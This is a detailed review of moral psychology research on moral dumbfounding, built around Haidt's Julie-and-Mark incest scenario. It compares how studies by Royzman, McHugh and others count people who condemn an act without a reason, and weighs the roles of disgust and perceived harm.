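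Answers given under time pressure are closer to a measure of belief, because people at least say that there was a victim. But people who have only a few seconds to answer and think the act is bad may say yes to almost any unfavourable question about it. A researcher could test for this by also asking hurried participants whether the act was expensive or illegal, and checking whether they say yes too often to those questions too. If they do, their answers about victims would partly express a moral verdict on the act rather than a belief that someone was harmed.

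Someone who believes that the siblings suffered should normally be able to say roughly how. She should also expect other signs of it, such as awkwardness at the next family gathering, and reconsider if she learns that they are happy. Students interviewed by Royzman and colleagues did some of this. Those who doubted the happy ending explained why in their own words and predicted, for example, that the siblings would struggle to form romantic ties with other people. Reaction times and changes in how people perceive suffering can't provide this kind of evidence.

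It is also unclear how much automatic perceptions of harm would count against Haidt's view. If people first sense that an act is wrong and then automatically see a victim, the verdict still came first, as he claims. He would only have to give up the idea that people always look for harms deliberately.

### Reasons that survive the happy ending

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argues in *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Stupefaction* (2012) that people who believed the story would still have reasons for their verdict. He calls the emphasis on contraception a "red herring", in a passage that Royzman and colleagues quote. In his view, the real danger was that Julie and Mark would irreparably harm their relationship as siblings, which birth control could not prevent.

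The happy ending of Haidt's story shows that this worry was wrong as a prediction, but it can still count against the siblings' decision. They didn't know how the night would turn out when they risked an irreplaceable relationship for an evening they thought would be "interesting and fun".

Other reasons do not depend on risk. Kronqvist and Elgabsi (2023), drawing on Jacobson, suggest in *Dumbfounded by the Facts?* that, for many listeners, the fundamental fact is that Julie and Mark are brother and sister. In one later version of his question, Haidt described them as two consenting adults "who happen to be siblings", as if that were incidental. Someone who thinks that a brother should not be his sister's lover has given a reason when he says "they're siblings", and an interviewer who replies that they used a condom has not addressed it.

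Kronqvist and Elgabsi argue that the method therefore produces the confusion it is supposed to discover. Listeners have to decide whether to think of the act as incest or as sex between consenting adults, and the interviewer keeps pushing them towards the second description. This may explain some of the silence in Haidt's interviews. This explanation is harder to test than the one Royzman and colleagues offer, because a person torn between two descriptions will look much like a person who has run out of reasons.

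Some reasons for keeping a general norm against incest do not depend on harm in any particular case. *Critiquing Consensual Adult Incest* argues that because people regard sex between close relatives as unthinkable, family members can be affectionate without anyone suspecting a sexual overture. General acceptance of incest could threaten that freedom, even if a single secret incident would not.

Jacobson shows that there are good reasons to condemn the siblings, but Haidt can fairly reply that these may play no part in students' verdicts, because the students may never have thought of them. To find out, a researcher has to ask the students. In the second study by Royzman and colleagues, 17 of the 21 students who condemned the act gave at least one reason that still applies when the story ends well, either a risk that the siblings took or a rule that they broke. Most of those students chose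 the risks from a printed list, though, and it is easier to recognise a good reason than to come up with one. The ten who added a moral rule in their own words are stronger evidence that ordinary people already have such reasons in mind.

### When and how to ask

Timing is difficult mainly because each answer can affect the next. If the credulity check comes before the verdict, it may suggest to people that harm is what matters, and may make them think of harms they would otherwise have missed. If it comes afterwards, people may predict harm to justify their verdict. The simplest remedy is to randomise the order and see whether it makes a difference. Leaving a few weeks between the two questions also helps, although some people will drop out and others may change their minds.

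It makes sense to test the story first on people who give no verdict, as Royzman and colleagues did with their 24 students. If most of them don't believe that the relationship will survive, the researcher should change the story or admit that the act in it is not harmless. But a pilot only shows what readers generally believe. To know whether a particular person condemned an act that she believed was harmless, the researcher needs to ask her for both her verdict and her belief about harm.

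If an interviewer will argue with people, the researcher should check before and after the argument whether they believe anyone was harmed. Without both checks, the researcher can't tell whether a person who withdraws a reason has also stopped believing it. The interviewer also shouldn't announce that nobody was harmed just before asking for reasons. It would be better to say, "Please tell me what you really think, even if it goes against something in the story."

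As for the wording, several things would make the answers easier to interpret:

- Ask about each kind of harm separately. "No bad consequences for them or those close to them" combines several claims, and a person who rejects it may be thinking of any one of them.
- Use a scale as well as a yes-or-no question. Someone who thinks that there is a 30 per cent chance of lasting damage has a real worry, but may not know whether to say that she "can believe" there will be none.
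- Ask who would suffer and how. The answer helps to distinguish a definite expectation from a vague sense that something bad must follow.
- Include a claim that people should find easy to believe, such as that the siblings will keep the secret. Anyone who rejects that as well may be rejecting the whole story.
- Ask separately about the story and about real life. "Did you accept that Julie and Mark were unharmed when you gave your answer?" is a different question from "Would a real brother and sister be unharmed?"

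The question about what people accepted when they gave their answer comes closest to what a two-part test needs, because it concerns the belief behind the verdict. But it relies on people remembering their own thinking correctly, and Haidt argues that they often can't, so I would not use it alone.

Researchers should report the verdicts of people who believed the story next to the verdicts of those who did not, with the number of people in each group. If most readers who condemn an act also doubt that it was harmless, that is a finding about why they condemn it, and it would be lost if researchers dropped the doubters without reporting them.

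## Counting the people who condemn without a reason

When Royzman and colleagues interviewed students about Julie and Mark, 15 of the 21 who condemned the act said they had no strong reason, but all 21 expected it to have bad consequences. A researcher would call 71 per cent of these students dumbfounded if the admissions were taken at face value, but none if the expected consequences counted as a reason. Estimates of how common dumbfounding is therefore depend on the rule for deciding who has a reason, and the rules researchers have used give very different answers.

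### Fifty-three students and three surveys

In their third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count only people who had nothing to support their verdict. Fifty-three students on a psychology course filled in three surveys during one semester. In the first, they read the story, said whether it was OK for the siblings to make love, and wrote down why. Four weeks later, they chose between the no-harm-no-foul standard and the view that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong. They then answered the two credulity questions, about the siblings' relationship and about bad consequences. Two weeks later, they answered questions about disgust, politics, and how much they cared about seeming virtuous or consistent.

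The researchers counted a student as lacking a reason to condemn the act if the student accepted the no-harm-no-foul standard and could believe both that the relationship would be unharmed and that nothing bad would follow. Fourteen students met these conditions, and ten of them had said the act was OK. The researchers interviewed the other four between the second and third surveys.

| | Students |
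|---|---|
| Took part | 53 |
| Said that the act was not OK | 36 |
| Also accepted the standard and believed that the act was harmless | 4 |
| Also meant "not OK" as their own verdict | 3 |
| Also changed none of their answers in the interview | 1 |

The interviewer showed each of the four a summary of their earlier answers and invited them to revise any of them, especially those about whether harm mattered. If they changed nothing, the interviewer pointed out the conflict. One of the two women withdrew her verdict and the other gave up the standard. One of the two men explained almost immediately that by "not OK" he had only meant that there is a norm against incest, and that he didn't condemn the siblings himself. The other man did condemn them, agreed that his answers conflicted, and changed none of them. He was the only student who met Haidt's definition of dumbfounding, a rate of 1 in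 53 (1.9 per cent).

The survey's only question was whether the act was OK, so without the interviews, the man who was just reporting a norm would have counted as condemning the siblings for no reason.

The 1.9 per cent is also a share of all 53 students, including 17 who never condemned the act and so could not have been dumbfounded. Among the 36 who did condemn it, the rate was 11 per cent before the interviews and 3 per cent after them. Because the sample is so small, one case in 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent.

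The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* raise two more objections. The researchers found one person who was dumbfounded even by their own criteria, and they did not test Haidt's main prediction, that harmless offences dumbfound people more often than harmful ones. A study that uses only the incest story can't test this prediction, however carefully the researchers decide whom to exclude.

### Doubt about the relationship, and disgust

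The published figures imply that 29 of the 32 students who doubted that the relationship would be unharmed had condemned the act four weeks earlier, compared with 7 of the other 21.

If disgust produces the verdict, as Haidt believes, it should predict the verdict too. In the last survey, students rated how much the story made them gag, feel sick and lose their appetite. Those who gave higher ratings had condemned the act more often.

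Royzman and colleagues ran a logistic regression, which estimates how well each of several factors predicts a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. They included both credulity questions, the no-harm-no-foul standard, disgust, politics and the student's sex. Doubt about the relationship predicted the verdict. So did politics, with conservative students condemning the act more often, but disgust did not. When they analysed just disgust and doubt about the relationship together, only the doubt clearly predicted the verdict.

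This is weak evidence against a role for disgust. The students rated their disgust six weeks after giving their verdict, and a person can briefly feel revulsion without losing their appetite. The regression also included six predictors but only 53 students, of whom only 17 had allowed the act. Doubting the relationship multiplied the odds of condemning the act by an estimated 45, or by 19 without the other predictors, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

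The link between doubt and condemnation is much better supported, and it helps explain why so few students were left to interview. Of the 36 who condemned the act, 32 either doubted that it was harmless or rejected the standard. If those 32 condemned it for that reason, the researchers were right to exclude them.

### Agreeing with a reason, stating it and applying it

In *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue that Royzman and colleagues were not justified in assuming that people who endorse a reason for condemning an act condemned it for that reason. Suppose John suggests going for a swim, and Pat says it would be too much effort. John then remembers that a surfing competition is on, so the beach will be crowded. Pat agrees that the crowd is a reason not to go, but he had already decided against it for another reason. Similarly, a student may condemn Julie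 and Mark out of revulsion, and weeks later agree that their relationship would probably suffer.

People *endorse* a reason if they agree with it when a researcher suggests it. They *state* it if they give it in their own words before anyone suggests it. They *apply it consistently* if they also judge other cases by it. When counting people who condemn without a reason, Royzman and colleagues excluded students who endorsed one. McHugh and colleagues think researchers should exclude people only if they also stated the reason and, where it concerns harm, applied it consistently.

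They also object to how Royzman and colleagues reduced the count from four cases to one. They point out that four cases in 53 is significantly more than none, and that the count fell only after an interviewer had confronted students with their inconsistencies. That confrontation is social pressure, which Royzman and colleagues had blamed for the dumbfounding in Haidt's interviews.

The statistical point is not very strong, because one of the four students had only been reporting a norm. Without that student, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is not significant by the usual standard. The test is also a strange choice, because it compares the students with an imaginary group of 53 in which nobody is dumbfounded, when one genuine case is enough to show that dumbfounding happens.

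The objection about pressure is better. Royzman and colleagues can reply that Haidt's definition requires people to hold to their verdict stubbornly, and that the only way to find out whether they will is to challenge them. But whether a verdict survives a challenge is a separate question from whether the person had a reason for it in the first place. The woman who withdrew her verdict had condemned the siblings about five weeks earlier, apparently without any reason that she accepted. Haidt could say that he would expect this of a verdict produced by a gut reaction. However, the researchers did not ask in the surveys whether she thought the siblings had taken a risk, so she may have had a reason they missed.

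### The same answers under different rules

McHugh and colleagues ran three online studies to see how much the rule matters. The first had 110 participants and the second 111, each a mix of people from two Irish colleges and workers on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The third had 502 participants, all from MTurk.

Participants first chose between the two statements about moral norms. They then did the standard computer task on the incest story, but also typed a reason for their first rating of the act just after giving it. They answered the credulity questions at the end.

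The researchers coded whether each typed reason mentioned harm or a moral norm. They counted even "It's just wrong" as stating a norm, because Royzman and colleagues had argued that people who say this are appealing to one. They could then apply several counting rules to the same answers.

| Whom the researchers exclude | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
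| Anyone who endorses a reason | 0 of 14 (0%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Anyone who endorses and states it | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| As above, but harm reasons count only if applied consistently | – | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

*Participants who said that the act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason, out of those left after the exclusions.*

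The percentages understate the difference between the rules, because the number of people left changes too. In the third study, 88 people said they could not think of a reason. Excluding everyone who endorsed a reason leaves 9 of them, while excluding only those who had also stated it leaves 52. McHugh and colleagues conclude that between 13 and 18 per cent of people showed dumbfounding, but the last rule they used in each study gives 7, 9 and 14 per cent of everyone who took part.

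Their counts also partly support Royzman and colleagues. Across the three studies, 91 per cent of the people who said they could not think of a reason endorsed one, either by doubting that the act was harmless or by calling norm violations inherently wrong. That is close to the 95 per cent among those who said they had a valid reason, and far above the 54 per cent among those who saw nothing wrong. The credulity questions came last, so some people may have predicted harm to justify a verdict they had already given. But if their verdicts were unrelated to these beliefs, it is hard to see why they held them so much more often than people who allowed the act.

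Of the 129 people in the three studies who said they could not think of a reason, 60 had both endorsed a reason and stated it earlier in the task. Some of the 60 had typed only something like "It's just wrong", and others may have accepted the counterarguments. A few may have wanted to finish, because anyone who claimed to have a valid reason had to type it out, and the MTurk workers earned 50 cents for the whole questionnaire. McHugh and colleagues point out that no interviewer was there to pressure anyone, so pressure can't be the whole explanation for dumbfounding. That seems right, although participants still read on the screen that Julie and Mark "did not harm anyone" just before they were asked how the act could be wrong.

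### Is boxing a fair comparison?

McHugh and colleagues tested whether people applied harm reasons consistently by asking them to rate two people who do something that could harm either of them. They also asked whether boxing is wrong, and whether contact sports such as rugby are wrong. In the second study, only one of the 111 participants was consistent across all three questions, so hardly anyone could count as having a harm reason by this standard.

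This test is much too demanding. It assumes that anyone who condemns the siblings because of harm must believe that any activity in which two people might get hurt is wrong, and almost nobody believes that. Someone can think it is wrong to risk a lifelong relationship for one evening's fun but acceptable for boxers to risk a broken nose for a sport they have trained for. In both studies that included these questions, people judged the general case more leniently if they had already read about boxing or rugby, presumably because the examples reminded them of risks they found acceptable.

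A fairer comparison would keep the harm the same and remove the incest. For example, a brother and sister might go on a television show for fun and reveal each other's secrets, at a similar risk to their relationship. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark because what they did could damage their relationship as siblings should have some objection to this too. McHugh and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out harm principles narrower than the one they tested.

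### What counts as a false exclusion

McHugh and colleagues also wanted to show that their rules made fewer mistakes, so they used the participants who chose "There is nothing wrong". These participants did not condemn the act, so they cannot have condemned it because of harm or a norm. If a rule excluded one of them for having such a reason, the researchers called it a *false exclusion*.

| People who saw nothing wrong but were excluded for | First study | Second study | Third study |
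|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a reason | 12 of 22 | 20 of 36 | 66 of 125 |
| Endorsing and stating it | 1 of 22 | 3 of 36 | 7 of 125 |
| As above, with consistency for harm reasons | – | 1 of 36 | 6 of 125 |

In their 2023 paper, McHugh and colleagues put the false-exclusion rate at 50 per cent under the old criteria and less than 10 per cent under their own. They call their own criteria "stricter". These criteria require more evidence that a person has a reason, so they exclude far fewer people.

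The first row is a problem for Royzman and colleagues. If half of the people who allow an act also agree with a reason for condemning it, agreeing with that reason can't be enough to make someone condemn it. Their own data show the same thing, because 7 of the 17 students who said the act was OK did not meet all the conditions for lacking a reason to condemn it.

But these false exclusions only made the sample smaller. They did not hide any dumbfounding, because a person who sees nothing wrong can't be dumbfounded. Adding back the 66 people excluded from the third study would lower the rate under the endorsement rule from 11 per cent (9 of 84) to 6 per cent (9 of 150).

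We can also learn little from the improvement in the second row. The researchers asked people to explain *their own* rating. Someone who thinks the act was fine will normally explain why, and is very unlikely to state a reason against it, so requiring a stated reason almost guarantees a low rate of false exclusions.

The important mistake is excluding a person who condemns the act and expects harm, but whose verdict isn't based on that harm. McHugh and colleagues are right that this can happen, but they can't tell us how often, because such a person would give the same answers as someone who condemns the act because of the harm.

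### Reasons that people express badly

Requiring people to state a reason leads to its own mistakes. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) studied three principles that guide people's verdicts about harm: harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it, and harming somebody as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. People generally mentioned the first two when they justified their verdicts, but not the third. A principle can therefore affect a verdict without being stated, so failing to state a reason is poor evidence that no reason affected the verdict. An intuitionist may still welcome this result, since people do not consciously reason from a principle they cannot report.

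In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) report that people can offer fewer reasons for their moral judgments when they have to concentrate on something else. The distraction presumably makes a belief harder to put into words but doesn't change the belief.

The hardest answers to classify are those like "It's just wrong". If McHugh and colleagues had counted people who gave such answers as having no reason, the number of dumbfounded people in their three studies would have risen from 129 to 191, or from 18 to 26 per cent of all participants. They think there is a good case for counting them this way. In their earlier interviews, people who gave such answers spent about as much time laughing or in silence as people who admitted having no reason.

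Royzman and colleagues found contrary evidence in their third study, in which 20 students explained their verdict with a statement such as "Incest is fundamentally wrong" or "Incest taboo". Four weeks later, these students were more likely than the rest to say that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong. This suggests that many of them really held the view they had stated briefly.

Some of these answers are better than others. "Brothers and sisters should not make love" states a rule, and an interviewer can ask whether the person applies it to half-siblings or to siblings who grew up apart. "It is immoral" only repeats the verdict, so it is sensible to ask what the person means. When Royzman and colleagues asked this in their interviews, all six students who had begun with a bare declaration went on to appeal to a norm or a code of conduct.

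### Which rule to use

Excluding everyone who endorses a reason makes sense if a researcher wants to show that dumbfounding exists. Anyone left who condemns the act does so while accepting that it harmed nobody and that only harm could make it wrong, which is difficult to explain away. But this rule gives only a minimum count of dumbfounded people, and it requires a large sample. In the first study by McHugh and colleagues, it left only 14 of 110 people, and 10 of those saw nothing wrong, so their finding of no dumbfounding rests on the other four.

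Excluding only those who also state the reason is better for measuring how many people can explain their verdicts. That is worth knowing in itself, because a member of parliament who votes to keep a law against incest, for example, ought to be able to say why, whatever produced the original verdict. But this rule will also count some people as dumbfounded who have a reason and express it badly, so researchers should not describe everyone it counts as having no reason.

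When someone claims that a verdict follows from a general principle, the researcher should test whether they apply that principle consistently. The researcher should first ask them to describe the principle in their own words, then choose cases it clearly covers. Otherwise they may fail the test only because the researcher assumed a cruder principle than the one they hold.

Collecting the answers needed for all these rules takes little effort. A researcher can then publish the count under each rule, as McHugh and colleagues did, together with the number of people who initially condemned the act.

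## Finding out whether the harm belief drives the verdict

In the third study by Royzman and colleagues, most students who doubted that Julie and Mark's relationship would be unharmed had condemned them, and most of the others had not. Suppose one of the doubters, Anna, expects the siblings to grow apart and says that they did wrong. She could have arrived at both answers in at least three ways.

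| Causal pattern | How Anna reached her answers |
|---|---|
| The harm belief causes the verdict | She expects the siblings to grow apart and condemns them for that reason |
| The verdict causes the harm belief | She condemns them at once, then assumes that something so wrong must end badly |
| Something else causes both | The story revolts her, and her revulsion makes her condemn the siblings and also expect them to suffer |

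The common cause could be the taboo itself instead of disgust. Anna may have grown up hearing people say that incest is both wrong and harmful, and picked up both beliefs from them.

All three patterns produce the same correlation. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one thing and see whether the other changes too. A verdict shows *dependence* on a harm belief if changing that belief alone changes the verdict. Convincing Anna that the siblings would be fine should soften her verdict if the harm belief produced it, but not if she only added that belief afterwards or if revulsion produced both. More than one pattern can also occur in the same person.

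### When harm ratings barely vary

Harmless-taboo stories make it hard to detect whether moral verdicts depend on beliefs about harm, because their writers try to remove the harm. Suppose people rate harm and wrongness from 0 to 10, and each extra point of harm adds one point of wrongness. All other influences together add two points of wrongness for half the people and subtract two for the other half.

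| Stories | Harm ratings | Wrongness ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied in harm | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 or 4, 2 or 6, 4 or 8, 6 or 10 | 0.75 |
| All written to be harmless | 2, 3 | 0 or 4, 1 or 5 | 0.24 |

Harm has the same effect in both rows, but it accounts for 56 per cent of the variation in wrongness in the first and only about 6 per cent in the second, because the harm ratings in the second row hardly vary. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. A low correlation between harm and wrongness across a set of harmless stories is therefore weak evidence that harm does not matter.

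Range restriction affected one question in the interviews by Royzman and colleagues because nearly all the students expected some bad consequence. It is less of a problem in the interviews by Haidt, Koller and Dias, where adults disagreed a good deal about whether anyone was hurt.

It is better to vary the harm within one story than to widen the range of harm by adding stories about murder and going for a walk. Adding those stories would produce a high correlation between harm beliefs and verdicts, but mostly because everyone condemns murder. We would learn little about whether harm beliefs drive verdicts on incest.

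### Risk and disgust in six stories

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggested that people condemn the acts in harmless-taboo stories because the characters took a risk. Their first experiment gave the incest and cannibalism stories to 238 Americans recruited online. The researchers made Julie and Mark first cousins so that verdicts would cluster less at one end of the scale. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences, and then how wrong it was. The two ratings correlated at 0.64 for the cous
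in story and 0.42 for the cannibalism story.

The question about risk always came first, which may have suggested to people that risk was relevant. It was also loosely worded, since someone might be certain that there *could* have been harm while thinking it very unlikely.

In the next two experiments, participants also rated how disgusted, angry, sad, afraid and distressed they felt. They answered these questions and the one about risk in random order, then gave their verdict. One group of 205 people read the same two stories. Another 200 people read four new stories about sexual acts, and each story stated that nobody suffered any harm or ill effects.

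| Story | Risk and wrongness | Disgust and wrongness | Risk and wrongness, holding disgust constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cousins | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Cannibalism | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Man and his grandmother | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Man and a dead coyote | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Siblings who share an apartment | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Siblings who kiss once | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

*The last column is calculated from the published correlations.*

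Stanley and colleagues point out that people who felt more disgust also saw more risk, so earlier studies that linked disgust to condemnation may have measured the effect of risk. This is a fair concern, but the effect of risk in their own results could equally be due to disgust. Disgust predicted the verdict better than risk did in five of the six stories. In the story about the cousins, holding disgust constant reduces the correlation between risk and wrongness from 0.61 to 0.18, while holding risk constant reduces the correlation between disgust and wrongness only from 0.80 to 0.67.

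In every story, people's disgust ratings leave some of the link between risk and wrongness unexplained. But a single rating is an imperfect measure of disgust, so disgust that it missed may explain part of the remaining link. The ratings may also exaggerate the importance of disgust. People say that a politician's lies disgust them when they mean that they strongly disapprove, so a disgust rating could partly be a second rating of wrongness.

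### What a reminder can show

Stanley and colleagues ran an experiment with 636 new participants to find out whether thoughts of harm make people condemn an act. Each participant read about either the cousins or the cannibalism. Half then read three ways the act could have caused harm but did not. In the cousins' case, the contraception could have failed, sex could have damaged their relationship, and friends and family could have found out. The other half read three neutral ways things could have gone differently, such as that the cousins could have been in Switzerland.

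People who read about possible harms rated the cousins 5.04 for wrongness on average, compared with 4.57 for those who read the neutral list. For the cannibalism, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11. The differences are 0.23 and 0.29 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about harms would give the harsher rating roughly 56 to 58 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

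Because each person read a randomly assigned list, this is better evidence of a cause than any of the correlations. The result for the cousins was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the similar result for the other story makes a fluke less likely.

It is less clear what the list changed in people's minds, because the researchers did not ask these participants how risky they thought the act was. The list may have made harm seem more likely, or only reminded people of risks they already knew about. It may also have hinted that the researchers disapproved, or made the story more unpleasant, since nothing on the neutral list is upsetting. A better comparison would have used unpleasant but harmless details, such as a bad smell in the cabin.

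Harm beliefs could still matter a lot despite the small effect, depending on how much the list raised perceived risk. A 0.47-point rise in wrongness would nearly match a half-point rise in perceived risk, but would be a weak response to a two-point rise. The list may not have changed readers' beliefs much, because most had probably thought of pregnancy already. The cannibalism story also left little room for harsher verdicts, because people who read the neutral list already rated its wrongness 6.11 out of 7.

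The experiment shows that thinking about harm can add to condemnation, but not that harm produced most of the condemnation in the first place, so it doesn't explain the 6.11. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the expectation of harm and measure how much the condemnation fell. Haidt's interviewers tried to remove it by argument, but when Royzman and colleagues repeated the procedure, students still expected harm.

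### When people presume harm

Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla (2007), in *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*, proposed that people who feel angry about a taboo act justify their anger by presuming that the act harmed someone. They first gave 94 psychology students at the University of Kent three stories, one about Julie and Mark, one about a club whose members leave their bodies to one another for sex after death, and one about a scientist who grows a steak from her own muscle cells and eats it. Each story had a version in which nobody suffered, one in which only the main characters suffered, and one in which other people did.

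Students judged the acts most wrong when other people suffered, less wrong when only the main characters did, and least wrong when nobody did. The taboo was the same throughout, which suggests that the verdict depends on harm, but some versions changed more than the harm. In one, the scientist serves the steak to her friends without telling them what it is, which many people would condemn whether or not anyone suffered.

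Even when the story described no harm, students tended to see some. They rated harm to other people at 6.07 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 5 meant equal benefit and harm. Angrier students saw more harm, while disgust made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for anger. This fits the idea that anger leads people to presume harm, but people also get angry because they think somebody has been hurt.

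To find out whether the verdict or the belief about harm came first, Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla ran two more experiments in which some students had to remember a seven-digit number. If presuming harm takes effort, this distraction should make students presume less harm without changing their verdict. The researchers compared the scientist's steak with a less shocking act, drinking an experimental memory drug. They asked separately whether the act harmed other people and whether it violated their rights.

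In the first of these experiments, undistracted students thought that eating the steak violated other people's rights more than taking the drug did. Among distracted students the difference was not significant. A direct comparison gave no sign that distraction mattered (p = 0.78), and the same effect can be significant in one group but not in another. The last experiment, with 95 students after exclusions, found a significant difference, but the paper contradicts itself about which group showed the effect. One sentence places it among the distracted students, and the next places it among the undistracted ones.

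Distraction did not affect the verdicts in either experiment, as Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla predicted. But they dropped students who misremembered the number, all of them from the distracted groups, so chance alone no longer determined who was in each group. And Gray, Schein and Ward found that people still saw victims when they had to answer quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that presuming harm takes effort.

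Answers to the question about rights are also hard to interpret, because someone who says that the scientist violated people's rights by eating her own cells may just be condemning her in other words. In the last experiment, the steak raised the average rating for violated rights from 2.56 to 3.45 out of 9, but it had no effect on how much students thought she had harmed anyone else. So the most carefully worded version of the experiment found little sign that the steak made people believe there was a victim.

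### From moral views to factual beliefs

Better evidence comes from questions on which people openly disagree about the facts. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked about invented dilemmas like the trolley problem and real issues like capital punishment. The more immoral people thought an act was, apart from its consequences, the less likely they thought it was to do any good. Someone who believes the state should never kill, for example, will tend to doubt that executions deter murder. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, people with strong moral convictions who considered themselves well informed were more likely to cite "facts" to support their position.

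These are again correlations, but Liu and Ditto also had people read essays on whether capital punishment is inherently right or wrong. The essays gave no information about its good or bad effects, yet reading them changed what people believed about both. This experiment tests whether verdicts cause harm beliefs, because it changes the moral view without changing the evidence. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue that people shape their factual beliefs to fit their moral intuitions, and so avoid admitting that an act can be wrong and still do some good.

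People can also move from a moral view to a factual belief for sensible reasons. Guglielmo discusses a study about a driver who has an accident while hurrying home to hide something. People held him more responsible for causing the accident if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding a gift. They might have wanted to blame a man they disliked, but they might also have inferred that someone who keeps cocaine at home drives recklessly. Similarly, Anna may believe that societies mostly forbid things that hurt people, and take the taboo on incest as evidence of harm. Her verdict would still have come before her belief about harm, but the belief would not be an excuse for the verdict.

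The effects of capital punishment are hard to measure, so people can believe what suits them, whereas Haidt's story describes a private act between two people and states how it turned out. Moral views may therefore influence beliefs about deterrence more than beliefs about whether Julie and Mark were hurt.

### Is disgust behind both answers?

If disgust can produce a verdict by itself, then disgusting people with something unrelated, such as a foul smell, might make their verdicts harsher. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies that tried this. They found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, about half the smaller effect that Stanley and colleagues got from listing harms. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average was −0.01. They add that even 0.11 is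 probably too high, because many of the studies changed other things along with disgust.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people mistake any passing disgust for a moral reaction. It is much less relevant to Julie and Mark, because there the disgust is a response to the act itself. People who are easily disgusted do tend to make harsher moral judgements. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of 0.23 in data from more than 72,000 people. But something else, such as a strict upbringing, could cause both the disgust and the harshness.

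A more direct test is to change the harm and the disgust in a story separately. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025) reports such an experiment with 196 American adults. They read about Jordan, who went to a crowded festival while ill. In some versions the illness was extremely contagious, and in others a doctor had said it posed no risk to anybody. Jordan either looked normal or was covered in oozing boils.

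Participants saw Jordan's behaviour as much more of a moral issue when the illness was contagious. Contagion accounted for about a third of the variation in their ratings, and the boils for almost none. However, they rated how far the behaviour was a moral issue for them, not how wrong it was. Jordan also didn't choose to have boils, whereas Julie and Mark chose to have sex. Disgust at someone's choices might therefore affect people's moral views even if disgust at someone's appearance doesn't.

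The researchers then tested an act that hardly anyone condemns. They asked 282 people about someone who starts or stops taking sleeping pills, and asked again after telling them that this choice leads to 2,000 extra traffic deaths a year or prevents 2,000. People rated the choice as morally worse after hearing that it caused deaths, and as morally better after hearing that it prevented them. This is good evidence that moral verdicts can depend on harm beliefs, because the same people gave ratings before and after, and there is no taboo about sleeping pills that could affect the results. But it doesn't show that people *need* to see harm before they condemn something.

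### A loop between harm and wrongness

In Schein and Gray's theory of dyadic morality, harm beliefs and verdicts cause each other. The theory can therefore explain why a list of possible harms makes people harsher, why students see harm in a private act that the story calls harmless, and why moral essays change beliefs about capital punishment. It also allows people to see different victims in the same act. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized* cites a study about defiling a dead animal, in which 35 per cent of participants said this could harm the person doing it, 40 per cent said the animal, and 5 per cent said society.

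In a 2025 review, Gray and Pratt treat harm to another person as the standard case of immoral harm. Their theory is easier to test as a result, because it predicts that harm to others should matter more than harm to oneself or to society. In a survey of 700 Americans for the research on health, people who thought being unhealthy hurts others were much more likely to see health as a moral issue. Beliefs about harm to oneself or to society made no clear difference once the researchers took the other answers into account. The researchers had expected all three kinds of harm to matter, so the result supports Gray and Pratt's narrower claim better than the researchers' own hypothesis.

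A theory in which seeing harm and judging an act wrong each cause the other fits almost any correlation between the two, so the informative cases are people who do one without the other. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, looked for such people among the 723 participants in their three studies of the incest story. If the theory is right, they argue, everyone should either see harm and condemn the act or see no harm and allow it. This prediction failed for 17 per cent of participants when anyone who doubted that the act was harmless was counted as seeing harm, and for 55 per cent when only those who mentioned harm in their own words were counted.

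The 17 per cent is a better objection than the 55 per cent, which is not a fair measure because people can believe in a harm without mentioning it. Schein and Gray could reply that their theory is about *degrees* of harm and wrongness, which yes-or-no answers capture poorly, and that some people answer any survey carelessly. Still, if the theory allows for no harmless wrongs, its defenders need to explain what the 17 per cent were thinking.

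### A habit of calling things wrong

McHugh and colleagues propose instead that people learn to sort acts into right and wrong much as they learn to sort other things. Frequent travellers learn to recognise quickly what belongs in a suitcase, and a child who keeps hearing adults call an act wrong comes to put it in that category automatically. Most acts that people call wrong hurt somebody, so the child also learns to associate wrongness with harm.

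This view is most convincing as an explanation of dumbfounding. People argue about lying and stealing, so they learn reasons along with the verdict. They rarely discuss incest except to say that it is wrong and change the subject, so they may learn only the verdict. McHugh and colleagues mention a Scottish parliamentary committee that dismissed a petition to legalise incest without discussion. They also point out that people have trouble explaining other classifications. Boyd and Keil, for example, found that people struggled to say why they had decided that an imaginary creature was or wasn't a cat.

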